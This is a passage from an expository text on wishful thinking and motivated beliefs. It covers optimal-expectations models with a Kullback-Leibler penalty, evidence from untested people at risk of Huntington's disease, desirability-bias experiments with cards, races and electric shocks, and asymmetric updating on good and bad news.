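The founder's belief reached certainty because only bad decisions could limit it. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that reality may constrain beliefs in other ways, and suggest adding a penalty for larger distortions. Caplin and Leahy (2019) add such a penalty, and *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) extends their results. In these models, moving away from the Bayesian belief takes psychological effort, perhaps because the person has to invent excuses or manage her memory.

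Let $p_s$ be the Bayesian probability of state $s$, $q_s$ the probability she adopts and $u_s$ the payoff of some action in that state. For that action, she chooses $q$ to maximize

$$\sum_s q_s u_s - \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{p_s}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal. The number $\rho$ measures her wishfulness, and a higher $\rho$ reduces the penalty for distorting her beliefs.

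Now move a sliver of probability from state $t$ to state $s$. Per unit moved, her anticipated payoff rises by $u_s - u_t$, and her cost rises by $\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\ln\frac{q_s}{p_s} - \ln\frac{q_t}{p_t}\right)$. At the best belief these must be equal for every pair of states, so $\ln(q_s/p_s) - \rho u_s$ has the same value in all of them. Since the probabilities add up to one,

$$q_s = \frac{p_s\,e^{\rho u_s}}{\sum_t p_t\,e^{\rho u_t}}.$$

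This is an exponential tilt, which multiplies each state's probability by an exponential of its payoff and rescales the results to total one. The derivation doesn't depend on feelings, so any procedure that rewards a belief for the payoff it predicts and penalizes Kullback-Leibler divergence from the evidence will produce the same tilt.

Putting this belief back into the first formula gives the action a score of

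$$\frac{1}{\rho}\ln \sum_s p_s\,e^{\rho u_s},$$

and she takes the action with the highest score. The logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, so she chooses exactly as an unbiased person would whose utility was $e^{\rho u}$ instead of $u$. That function curves upwards, which gives large payoffs extra weight and makes her more willing to take risks.

Suppose $\rho = 1$ and the choice is between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 1.8. The gamble is worth 0.9 on average, so an unbiased person takes the sure 1. For the wishful person, the sure option's score before the logarithm is taken is $e^1 = 2.72$, and the gamble's is $(1 + e^{1.8})/2 = 3.52$. She gambles, and believes that she will win with probability $e^{1.8}/(1 + e^{1.8})$, or 0.86, so she expects 1.54 rather than 0.9. If $\rho$ were below about 0.25, she would take the sure 1. Her payoff would then be the same in both states, so she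 would have no reason to distort their probabilities and would believe that each has probability 0.5.

The formula for $q_s$ has the same form as Matějka and McKay's rule for an inattentive agent. Their exponential reweights how often she takes each action, whereas here it reweights her beliefs about the world, and separation fails.

The tilt is hard to detect. It multiplies the odds she assigns to winning by $e^{1.8}$, about 6. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds, so tilting a belief after the evidence arrives gives the same result as starting from a tilted prior and updating by the rule. As long as she keeps the gamble and its prize stays the same, her beliefs are the same as those of someone who started with a mistaken prior, and they pass the previous section's averaging test. The two people would differ if the prize rose to 3, because the wishful person's belief would rise to 0.95 while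 the mistaken person's would stay at 0.86.

How far the gambler's belief shifts depends on the exact form of the cost of distortion, which nobody has measured well. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, show that a broad class of costs shifts belief towards states with high payoffs. Under one of their alternatives, which uses squared differences, the gambler would put her chance of winning at 0.73 and still gamble, assuming the same cost per unit of distortion. A variant in Burgh and Melo's *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2025) puts no cost on distortion up to a limit and rules out any beyond it. If the limit let her double any probability, she would be certain of winning. The predicted direction of the bias is therefore more reliable than the figure of 0.86.

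Augias and Barreto use the tilt to explain why health campaigns can disappoint. Suppose an illness costs 10, and a treatment costs 2 and prevents 80% of cases. A person's risk of infection is either 10% or 50%. An unbiased person takes the treatment once the probability that her risk is 50% exceeds 37.5%. With $\rho = 1$, a wishful person waits until the evidence supports a probability of 86%, so a campaign would need much stronger evidence to persuade her. She has the most to gain from fooling herself about going untreated, because that choice has the best possible outcome and its payoff varies most with the true risk.

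### Whether choices can reveal such beliefs

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. The equivalence with $e^{\rho u}$ makes that difficult, because someone watching the gambler can't tell whether she expects to win or likes risk. Spiegler's *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics* (2008) examines a wider dispute about this method, using models in which beliefs carry utility. On a narrow reading of the method, maximizing utility and making the observed choices are the same thing, and a model that separates them is suspect. According to Brunnermeier and Parker, earlier work by Spiegler and Kfir Eliaz showed that anticipatory utility also causes problems for inferring preferences from people's choices about what information to get.

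Optimal expectations conflict directly with the narrow reading. If someone can choose between a sure 1.3 and an even chance of 1.8 or 0, and anticipation and outcome count equally, the sure option gives her 1.3 twice, or 2.6. If she becomes certain that she will win the gamble, it gives her 1.8 in anticipation and 0.9 on average in reality, or 2.7, so she gambles. But suppose she is also offered a second gamble, which wins 2 when the first one wins and loses 2 when it doesn't. Certainty would now lead her to take the second gamble, which gives only 2.0 in total. To stay with the first, she would have to keep her believed probability of winning below 0.91, and its total would fall to 2.54. She therefore does best with the sure 1.3. An option she never takes has changed her choice between the other two, which can't happen if she is maximizing a fixed utility.

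Brunnermeier and Parker think such context effects support the theory, because people show them too. The version with a Kullback-Leibler penalty avoids them, since it gives each action a score that doesn't depend on the other options. But for that reason, an agent with ordinary preferences and a taste for risk could make the same choices. Neither version both follows the usual rules of choice and predicts choices that ordinary preferences couldn't explain.

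Brunnermeier and Parker's theory has more trouble explaining why people avoid bad news, which is among the best-known signs of a motivated belief. They say that their agents could be better off without some information, but also that an agent who takes her beliefs at face value wouldn't choose to delay receiving it. A woman who is sure that she is healthy expects a test to confirm it, so she has no reason to fear the result. The theory can explain why she refuses the test only if some part of her knows that the result could deprive her of that belief.

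Their broader defence, written before Spiegler's chapter, is that the usual alternative is no more coherent. Economists who assume accurate beliefs say these make people as well off as possible, but that is true only if looking forward to things doesn't affect how people feel now. They also argue that a theory that specifies what beliefs are for is more disciplined than one that allows any prior. Both points are fair, but neither shows how to identify a belief from choices. For that, it helps to ask people what they believe and compare their answers with an independent measure of the facts.

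### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually destroys control of movement and thought, usually from early middle age, and has no cure. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. A blood test, with laboratory costs of 200 to 300 dollars, shows with certainty whether the child has inherited it. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used data on 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined a study, and reports that only about 7% took it over ten years.

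At regular visits, participants gave their chance of carrying the gene on a scale from 0 to 100, and clinicians examined them for signs of the disease. Among untested people who clinicians were at least 99% confident had the disease, the average answer was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance they carried the gene. These people also seemed to act on their answers. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, after adjusting for age, sex and education. Untested people mostly behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it.

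Money doesn't seem to explain why so few people took the test. Of those who didn't, 60% said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason, while 20% named the financial cost and 8% the time. Some people do take the test once they have acknowledged their symptoms, when they have little left to learn from it. In a separate group of patients who noticed symptoms before being tested, 75% went on to take it.

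Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of optimal expectations in which a person decides whether to test before her belief is settled. Being healthy with the right plans is worth 1, and being ill with the right plans is worth 0. For illustration, we can assume that the wrong plans reduce either value by 0.5 and that anticipation counts 0.3 times as much as the outcome. At a 50% risk, an untested person believes that she is healthy and plans accordingly. Testing would gain her 0.25 on average by correcting her plans, but she would lose 0.15 in anticipation. The net gain is 0.10, which a little expense or trouble could outweigh. If anticipation counted at least half as much as the outcome, she would never test. This version supplies what the original theory lacked, because the person deciding whether to test knows what she would lose.

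Three years later, Oster and colleagues (2016) published a corrigendum. The original paper had plotted people's beliefs against their "actual risk" at each level of symptoms and found them too optimistic at every level. The calculation of actual risk contained an error, and better data had since become available. In the corrected figure, only people with more advanced symptoms are too optimistic, while those with few symptoms are right about their risk, so the overall bias is smaller than first reported. The participants' answers were correct as published, and the comparison with the clinicians' confidence ratings doesn't use the faulty calculation.

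The correction matters for the theory because, with the numbers above, the model predicts that anyone whose risk is below about 73% will believe it is zero. People with few symptoms can most easily be hopeful, and most of them could persuade themselves that they have no risk without ignoring any visible sign. If their beliefs are accurate on average, either they care less about anticipation than the model requires or something else limits what they can believe, such as the psychological cost in Augias and Barreto's version.

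Even the optimism of people with advanced symptoms has other possible causes. The clinicians did not share their assessments with participants, so someone who hadn't noticed her own symptoms could reasonably put her chance of having the disease at about 50%. That is close to the average answer in the group the clinicians thought almost certain to have it. Missing information could therefore explain much of that average, though it is a poor explanation for the 11% who said there was no chance.

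Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, suggest that patients may not notice their symptoms because the disease damages brain circuits that people use to recognize their own deficits. In studies they review, patients underestimated their own problems but judged other people's abilities accurately. Some who already knew that they carried the gene still failed to notice their first symptoms, although the test result should have left them no room to believe they didn't carry it. Klinowski and Paulsen also point out that the share of people reporting no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. In the optimal expectations model, that share can only fall as the risk rises.

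Oster and colleagues had considered whether mental confusion might explain the answers. They argued against this because people with fairly low symptom scores, who were unlikely to be badly impaired, also failed to revise their beliefs enough. The corrigendum weakens this argument by showing that people with few symptoms were accurate. Optimism that appears only as the disease advances is consistent with the disease itself causing it, but it could also come from a growing wish to deny bad news, and the data can't separate the two.

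Brain damage can't explain why so many people without symptoms avoid the test, and people avoid tests for other diseases too. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi by Rebecca Thornton in which 20% of participants didn't collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to do so. Such avoidance is evidence that people care about what they believe, but it is weaker evidence that their beliefs are distorted. In an earlier model by Kőszegi, patients have accurate beliefs and still stay away from the doctor, because they would rather live with a known risk than find out whether they are ill.

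## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

People at risk of Huntington's disease differ in their hopes, their symptoms and perhaps their ability to notice symptoms, so researchers can't isolate the effect of hope from their answers. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing which outcome each participant wants. Psychologists have used such experiments since the 1950s to test for desirability bias, in which wanting an outcome makes a person judge it more likely. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter words the question.

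### Assigning the wish at random

Suppose 200 people watch the first half of a football match between Red and White. A coin flip decides whether each person gets a ticket that pays 20 dollars if Red wins or if White wins, and everyone then estimates the probability that Red will win. Lifelong Red fans and good judges of football are equally likely to get either ticket, so with enough people the two groups should give about the same average estimate if the tickets have no effect. If the people with Red tickets average 56% and those with White tickets average 48%, the tickets caused the 8-point gap. Nobody needs to know Red's true chance, so a miscalculation like the one Oster and colleagues had to correct can't affect the result. The participants, like the founder's brother with his shares, must also have no influence over the outcome.

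*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, describes several surveys that found strong correlations between what people hoped would happen and what they predicted. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Among more than 1,000 soccer fans, 93% predicted a victory for their own team. But such surveys don't randomly assign which outcome people want, so we can't tell from the correlations whether wishful thinking or something else caused them. Some voters choose the candidate they already expect to win, which is known as the bandwagon effect, and others may have learned something that raised both their hopes and their expectations.

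### Card draws and the 2007 meta-analysis

The most common experiment uses a pack of cards. In 1951, the psychologist Marks told children what share of the cards in a pack were pictures and asked whether they expected to draw one. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost a point in others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61% expected to draw a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

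Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over it. They separated predictions, in which people say what will happen, from likelihood judgements, in which people give a probability or say how confident they are. They combined the results where the reports gave enough detail.

| What people judged | Type of answer | Participants | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
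|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Prediction | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgement | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Contests between people or firms | Likelihood judgement | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means, for example, that if 40% of people predict a card when they don't want it, about 60% predict it when they do. This average leaves out the children Marks tested, whose bias was far larger than anyone else's. An effect of 0.20 standard deviations is small by the usual conventions. If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect would be a shift of 4 points. The 0.20 average may be slightly too high, because it leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect and did not report enough detail to be included.

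Paying people to be accurate, or telling them to be, made little difference. The odds ratio for predictions was 2.09 in studies that did either and 2.31 in the others. But there were so few studies that a moderate effect of paying for accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

Wanting an outcome had almost no effect on likelihood judgements about games of chance, possibly because participants didn't need to judge anything. Someone who has just heard that five of the ten cards are marked can simply answer "50%". To test whether wishes affect estimates, experimenters had to use events for which participants must work out the probability themselves.

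### Failures to find the effect, and the salience objection

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1993), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, tested whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier, using seven experiments. In the first four, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing a given colour at random. They had to judge the proportions by eye, which left room for wishful error, but their estimates were no higher when the colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

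The next two experiments used stories about rivals, such as two firms competing for a contract. Details that made one firm more attractive didn't raise its estimated chance of winning. The estimates rose slightly, by about 0.15 standard deviations, only when participants stood to win a prize if that firm won. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones index of US share prices would move by 20 points or more in a week. Some would get a ticket for a 75-dollar lottery if it did, and others would get one if it didn't. The two groups gave similar estimates. The experimenters had promised 20 dollars to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested that this might have suppressed a bias, which would mean the bias was weak enough for a single small prize to remove it.

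The same researchers then studied football, where wishful thinking is supposed to be common. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2007), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar asked people to estimate teams' chances in the 2002 and 2006 tournaments and promised them money if one randomly chosen team won its next match. People gave that team a better chance than did others who would be paid if its opponent won. In a follow-up, the experimenters offered no money and only described one team as "of special interest", and the effect was very similar in size. Promising money for a team's victory makes people want it to win, but it also draws their attention to the team, and attention alone might have raised the estimates. The researchers preferred that explanation because it covered both results.

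The follow-up doesn't settle the matter, because calling a team special may also make people want it to win. In two dart-throwing experiments that Krizan and Windschitl review, people arbitrarily assigned to a team thought it more likely to win than their opponents did. A better test would compare winning money with losing the same amount, since both outcomes draw attention but people want only one. The card experiments already make this kind of comparison with points. The marked card matters whether it wins or loses a point, but people still predict it more often when it wins. Salience therefore can't explain the bias in card predictions, but it could still plausibly explain many of the biased likelihood judgements about contests.

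### Guessing in a hopeful direction

By 2010, researchers had run 12 experiments that asked for predictions about marked cards, and all 12 had found a significant bias. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, considered four explanations. One was that the experimenters had influenced the answers, since the person asking for each prediction usually knew which card would pay. To rule this out, they had a computer tell 15 students what each card was worth and record their predictions, so that the experimenter knew neither. The students also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction, and the bias remained.

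The other three explanations put the bias at different points in the person's thinking. Her estimate might be biased, so that four cards in ten seem like more when she wants one of them. Or she might judge the chance fairly at 40% but require less evidence to predict a card she wants than one she doesn't. Windschitl and colleagues proposed a third possibility, biased guessing, in which she estimates the chance fairly but treats her prediction as a guess, because nobody can know which card will come up, and guesses the one she wants. Predicting a card with a 40% chance instead of one with a 60% chance costs her only 5 cents on average.

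Trivia questions provide a test that doesn't involve chance, because their answers are already fixed. The same researchers asked people questions such as whether a whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and used money to make them hope for one of the answers. Overall, they found no significant bias towards the hoped-for answer. Bias appeared only on a few questions so hard that people saw no reason to favour either answer.

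They therefore expected more randomness to lead to more wishful predictions. *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, reports six studies that tested this with events people were unsure about partly because they lacked knowledge. In the first, 53 students examined pairs of toy cars and predicted which would win a race down a ramp. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to the blue or the yellow team, and students whose team won enough races got a snack. Half the races were on smooth tracks, and half were on a board covered with bumps and posts that sent cars off course.

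When the two cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win 75% of the time if they were on the yellow team and 43% of the time if on the blue team. When one car looked clearly faster, the gap fell to 3–8 percentage points. The bumps made no significant difference, although students recognized that races on the bumpy board depended more on chance. Even a board with many more obstacles didn't increase the bias.

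The last two studies used a computer game with 256 online participants, who saw two coloured grids for four seconds and predicted which of two robots had collected more squares of a certain colour. For some participants, the full count decided the winner, so the answer was already on the screen. Being on a robot's team raised their predictions of its victory by about 13 percentage points. For the others, a randomly chosen section of the grid decided the winner, and being on the team raised predictions by about 20 points. Randomness strengthened the bias a little in this game but wasn't necessary for it. The biased-guessing account can still explain the card results, but it has to include some other reason why a prediction feels like a guess.

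Across the studies, the average bias was 1.11 standard deviations, which is large, but it is a poor measure of how far anyone's estimate moved. If 100 people all believe that two cars have the same chance of winning, and each breaks the tie by predicting a win for her own team's car, their predictions will show the largest possible bias even though all their estimates are correct.

### Why predictions and likelihood judgements differ

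People who think one team is likelier to win should predict that team. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested whether people do this. They showed 269 students about six minutes of a college basketball game and stopped the video with ten seconds left, when the White team had the ball but was one point behind. A coin flip had assigned each student a team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. Some students then predicted which team would win, while others judged which was more likely to win. Both groups chose between the same two teams, so a finer response scale in one group could not explain any difference between them.

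Among students asked to predict the winner, 75% chose their own team. Among those asked which team was more likely to win, 49% did, as expected without bias. Almost all of the difference came from the students assigned to White, the team that was behind. Of these, 74% predicted White would win, but only 31% said White was more likely to win.

The students had watched the game before they knew which question they would get, so the two groups should have formed the same impression of the teams' chances. The difference therefore probably arose when they chose their answers, although the question might also have led some to reconsider what they had seen. In a separate survey of 101 people, respondents tended to see "Which team will win?" as somewhat more of a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?", by about half a point on a five-point scale.

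Park and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an obstacle race between two athletes, Hobie and Cody, in which Hobie led throughout. Of the people assigned to Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, while 44% said he was more likely to win. Of the people assigned to Hobie, 15% said Cody was more likely to win, so in this race wishes affected likelihood judgements as well as predictions. Unlike in the basketball study, these participants knew beforehand that they would be making a prediction, which may have biased how they interpreted the race. In a further study of 354 people, all assigned to Cody, 66% predicted that he would win, and between 41% and 44%, depending on the wording, thought he was more likely to win.

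The obvious interpretation is that the likelihood judgement reflects a person's estimate, while the prediction expresses hope. Unlike the founder's inflated forecast to her investors, the prediction would not be an attempt to deceive anyone. Experts can give such mismatched answers about their own work. In research on petroleum exploration that Park and colleagues cite, many explorers predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30%.

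People's behaviour complicates this interpretation. Students in the basketball study also made a choice meant to show how they would act, and their choices closely followed their predictions. In earlier research with the same game, people often prepared as if their preferred team would win. If an estimate is the probability a person acts on, the prediction might be closer to it, and the likelihood judgement might be the careful answer people give to a question that sounds like a test. But the students chose after making their predictions, and may have wanted to be consistent. People do seem to care about consistency. *Not by desire alone* (Russo and Corbin, 2016) used a reasoning puzzle to make some of its 708 baseball fans value consistency more. This increased the bias when fans named the team they wanted to win before predicting the winner, and reduced it when they predicted first.

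In card experiments, people tend to bet more on a marked card when drawing it would also win them a prize. Betting gives people a financial reason to act on their real beliefs, but Krizan and Windschitl point out that they may simply dislike betting against themselves. Someone who loses a dollar if a marked card comes up could bet on that card to soften the loss, but she may refuse because it feels like bad luck or takes the fun out of the game. Her bets would then look wishful even if her estimate was unbiased.

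### Anticipating shocks and losses

Unlike most of these experiments, which offered people something to hope for, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) gave them something to fear. In the first of its five experiments, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials, a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful electric shock within the next eight seconds, and on others a right tilt did. People's answers had no effect on the shock, and they earned more by answering correctly.

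The measure of wishful thinking was accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. Someone who identified 75% of safe patterns and 65% of dangerous ones, for instance, would score 10 points. The dangerous direction switched between trials, so a general habit of answering "left" could not produce a difference.

People were significantly less accurate on dangerous patterns. The same was true in three online experiments where the threat was losing money, bringing the total to 1,114 participants. In the shock experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings showed a similar bias even though the payment rule rewarded honest ratings. This is better evidence of a shift in estimates than a prediction about a basketball game. Salience doesn't explain the bias, because extra attention to the dangerous pattern should have made people report it more often,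 but they reported it less often.

The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, as it was for toy cars that looked equally fast. Accuracy pay had a less straightforward effect. Engelmann and colleagues describe wishful thinking with a model like those in the previous section, in which a person gains comfort from believing that she is safe but loses money through wrong answers. Her best shift in belief is

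$$b = \frac{\sigma q Z}{M + 2\lambda}.$$

Here $Z$ is how bad the shock or loss is, $q$ is its chance after a dangerous pattern, and $\sigma$ is how much dread matters to her. $M$ is the prize for accuracy, and $\lambda$ is how hard it is for her to fool herself, which is higher when the evidence is clear. If $\lambda$ were negligible, raising the prize from 1 euro to 20 euros, as the shock experiment did, should have reduced the shift by 95%.

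In the first three experiments, higher prizes didn't reduce the bias. People took longer to answer but were no more accurate, because the pattern had already disappeared and extra effort couldn't recover it. In the fourth experiment, people saw 100 red and blue dots for up to 40 seconds and judged which colour was more common, so they could do better by looking longer or counting. Raising the prize from 5 pence to 10 pounds reduced the bias among people who put in more effort and became more accurate. The larger prize seems to have helped by motivating people to get better evidence, which made it harder for them to deceive themselves.

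A large $\lambda$ could explain why prizes alone had no effect, because $M$ would then be a small part of the total cost. But the shift should still grow in proportion to $Z$. When the second experiment raised the possible loss from 10 pence to 5 pounds, people reported more anxiety, but their bias didn't change significantly. People don't seem to have weighed comfort against accuracy as closely as the model requires.

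A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared possible losses with possible gains. The bias appeared again for losses. For gains, people were pessimistic and tended not to see the pattern that would pay. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that anxiety and other negative emotions drive wishful thinking more strongly than pleasant anticipation does. They also found that people who reported more anxiety were more biased. But in both the gain and loss conditions, people tended not to report the pattern tied to money. A reluctance to report that anything important was about to happen could produce both results. This reluctance would be hard to distinguish from wishful thinking in an experiment where the only important outcomes are bad.

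### How large and how general the effect is

Wanting an outcome reliably makes people more likely to predict it, at least when the evidence for each outcome is about equal. This has held in experiments with cards, toy cars, computer games and sports, whether or not people were paid for accuracy. The effect on stated probabilities is smaller and much less consistent. Among the likelihood judgements that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed, the bias ranged from 1.30 standard deviations towards the desired outcome in the first darts experiment to 0.63 away from it in the jar of beads experiment. In their own trivia contest, people overestimated their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and underestimated them in hard ones, such as baroque music. This suggests that they considered how hard the questions would be for their teammate but forgot that the opponent faced the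 same ones.

Economists' experiments with possible gains have had equally mixed results. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Mayraz found wishful thinking in 2011, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found pessimism in 2022. Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks. The evidence is more consistent for shocks and losses, though most of it comes from a single research team. That team also found that the strength of the bias varied between people but was stable within each person, so a few people may have a strong bias even when the average is small.

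These studies mainly tested students and online workers, with candy bars, small sums of money or brief shocks at stake. People may care far more about a cure or a successful company, but they also have more to lose by being wrong, so the bias could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. A shift of 4 percentage points, the illustrative size of the average effect for contests, would raise the founder's estimate from 50% to 54%, still below the 56% at which she should give up her job. To reach 80%, she would need a much stronger bias than most of these experiments found, or some other source of error.

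## How people reach conclusions they want through search, weighting and memory

The founder forms her estimate over months, and her wishes can affect which evidence she looks for, how heavily she weighs it and how much of it she remembers. Small effects at each stage could add up to a large one. They distort her estimate unless she allows for them.

### Why people need a justification

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it "that would persuade a dispassionate observer", and believe it only if they succeed. For example, a student who wants to do well at university may search her memory for past successes and think of reasons why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she has retrieved only part of what she knows, or that she might have built the opposite case if she had wanted to.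 Strong evidence can still force her to accept an unwelcome conclusion. This fits the experiments with toy cars and striped patterns, in which wishes mattered most when the evidence was unclear.

If people need arguments to support the conclusions they want, those who are better at constructing arguments might deceive themselves more. Bénabou cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggesting that more educated or numerate people can be more prone to distorted inferences about issues such as gun control and climate change, but not about neutral issues.

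Wanting to be right has a different effect from wanting a particular answer. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, telling people that they would have to justify their judgements helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave a judgement, made no difference, so the errors seem to have arisen while people were taking in the evidence.

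Kunda's theory is hard to test because people who want to believe something usually have prior beliefs that support it. A student who has always done well has good reason to blame one bad mark on a poor exam, whether or not her pride is at stake. In the 1970s, critics argued that prior beliefs could explain all the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still treats how to distinguish the effects of motivation from those of prior beliefs as an open question. The most useful experiments therefore randomly assign who gets good news.

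### Stopping the search early or late

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment on when people stop looking for evidence. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had people put saliva on a paper strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result.

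Waiting longer isn't a bias in itself. Most people rightly assume that they are healthy, so a result that suggests illness is surprising and deserves a second look. Whether they are biased depends on how they use the extra evidence.

Suppose 1,000 people take a home test for an illness that half of them have. The test is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. Everyone who gets a good result stops, and everyone else repeats the test once.

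| Results | Healthy people | Ill people | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Bad, then good | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Bad twice | 20 | 320 | 94% |

Someone who counts every result will arrive at the figure in the last column. Her estimate is right even though her search was lopsided, with only bad news making her test again. The average estimate across all 1,000 people is 50%, which satisfies the averaging rule from the section on rational inattention. Even someone who remembers only her last result can estimate her risk correctly if she also remembers that she retests only after bad news. If her last result was good, she should put her risk at 27%, because 180 of the 660 people who finish with a good result are ill.

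The bias comes from treating the last result as if it were the only one. A person who does this estimates her risk at 20% after a good result and 80% after a bad one, and the average estimate falls to 40%. According to Kunda's theory, she needs a respectable reason to ignore the first result, and she may tell herself that she must have done that test wrong.

An agent can let its goals decide what evidence to look at without biasing its estimate, as long as it accounts for how it chose that evidence. The estimate becomes distorted when the agent treats the selected evidence as a fair sample.

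### Giving good news more weight

People might also see all the evidence and weigh it unevenly. A simple model of this has two learning rates. If $e$ is a person's estimate and $x$ is a new figure that bears on it, her new estimate is

$$e' = \begin{cases} e + \alpha_{+}(x - e) & \text{if the news is good,} \\ e + \alpha_{-}(x - e) & \text{if the news is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The boat's filter in the first section uses a rule of this form, but it applies a single rate, the Kalman gain, whether a reading moves the estimate up or down.

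Suppose $\alpha_{+}$ is 0.6 and $\alpha_{-}$ is 0.3, and a woman learns that 30% of people like her will suffer a burglary. If she had put her own risk at 40%, the figure is good news, and she lowers her estimate by 6 points to 34%. If she had put her risk at 20%, the figure is bad news, and she raises her estimate by only 3 points to 23%. More evidence won't remove the bias. If she keeps receiving figures of 20% and 40% equally often, her estimate will hover around 27% instead of 30%, because at that level a figure of 20% lowers it by 4 points and a figure of 40% raises it by 4 points.

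Responding more strongly to one piece of news than another can be correct if it is more informative, so economists compare people's responses with what Bayes' rule implies. In 2011, David Eil and Justin Rao gave people feedback on how their intelligence or attractiveness compared with others'. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but their responses to bad news were much less predictable and didn't reflect how strong the news was. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues found that people gave more weight to good feedback about their ability than to bad, and also changed their estimates too little overall. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment where people's self-image wasn't at stake.

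Psychologists have mostly studied how people update their beliefs about future misfortunes. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues used a method in 2011 in which people estimate their own risk of events such as burglary or cancer, learn the average risk for people like them, and then estimate again. People tend to change their estimates more when the average is lower than their first estimate than when it is higher.

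### Disputes about the asymmetry

*Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (Drobner, 2020) lists 15 studies from psychology and neuroscience, of which 14 found that people gave good news more weight than bad news. The economics results were more mixed. Of eight studies, two found the same pattern, two found the opposite, and four found no difference straight after the feedback.

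Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that the misfortune studies had a statistical flaw. The standard analysis counts news as good if the average risk is lower than a person's estimate of her own risk. But people can have sound reasons to think their own risk differs from the average, so the news should count as good or bad depending on whether the average is lower or higher than they had thought.

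Suppose three non-smokers know that not smoking cuts their odds of an illness to three-eighths of the average odds. They think the average risk is 20%, 40% and 60%, so they put their own risks at 9%, 20% and 36%. All three then learn that the average is 30%, and each uses Bayes' rule to revise their own risk to 14%. The standard analysis counts 30% as bad news for the people who started at 9% and 20%. One goes up by 5 points and the other down by 6, so on average they seem to ignore it. The analysis counts 30% as good news for the person who started at 36%, who drops by 22 points. As a group, the three look very optimistic, even though they all updated correctly.

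Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that unbiased people can look optimistic in this task, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests that still showed the asymmetry. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers rarely know what else each person knows about her own risk, and therefore what she should conclude from the average risk.

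Experiments with feedback on a test have an advantage here, because the researcher knows how likely each piece of feedback was. They can also be compared with experiments where the news affects only money. In one such experiment, published in 2021, Kai Barron found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news, and people's updating was on average close to Bayes' rule. Together with the control experiment by Möbius and colleagues, this result suggests that people protect their self-image more than their hopes of earning money.

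Drobner proposed another reason for the mixed results. If people distort beliefs because they enjoy them, they gain little from a flattering belief when they are about to learn the truth. Drobner tested this with 200 participants in Munich, who took an IQ-style quiz and estimated their chances of each rank in a group of four. Half were then told that they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and the other half were told that they wouldn't. After that, everyone learned whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated their chances again.

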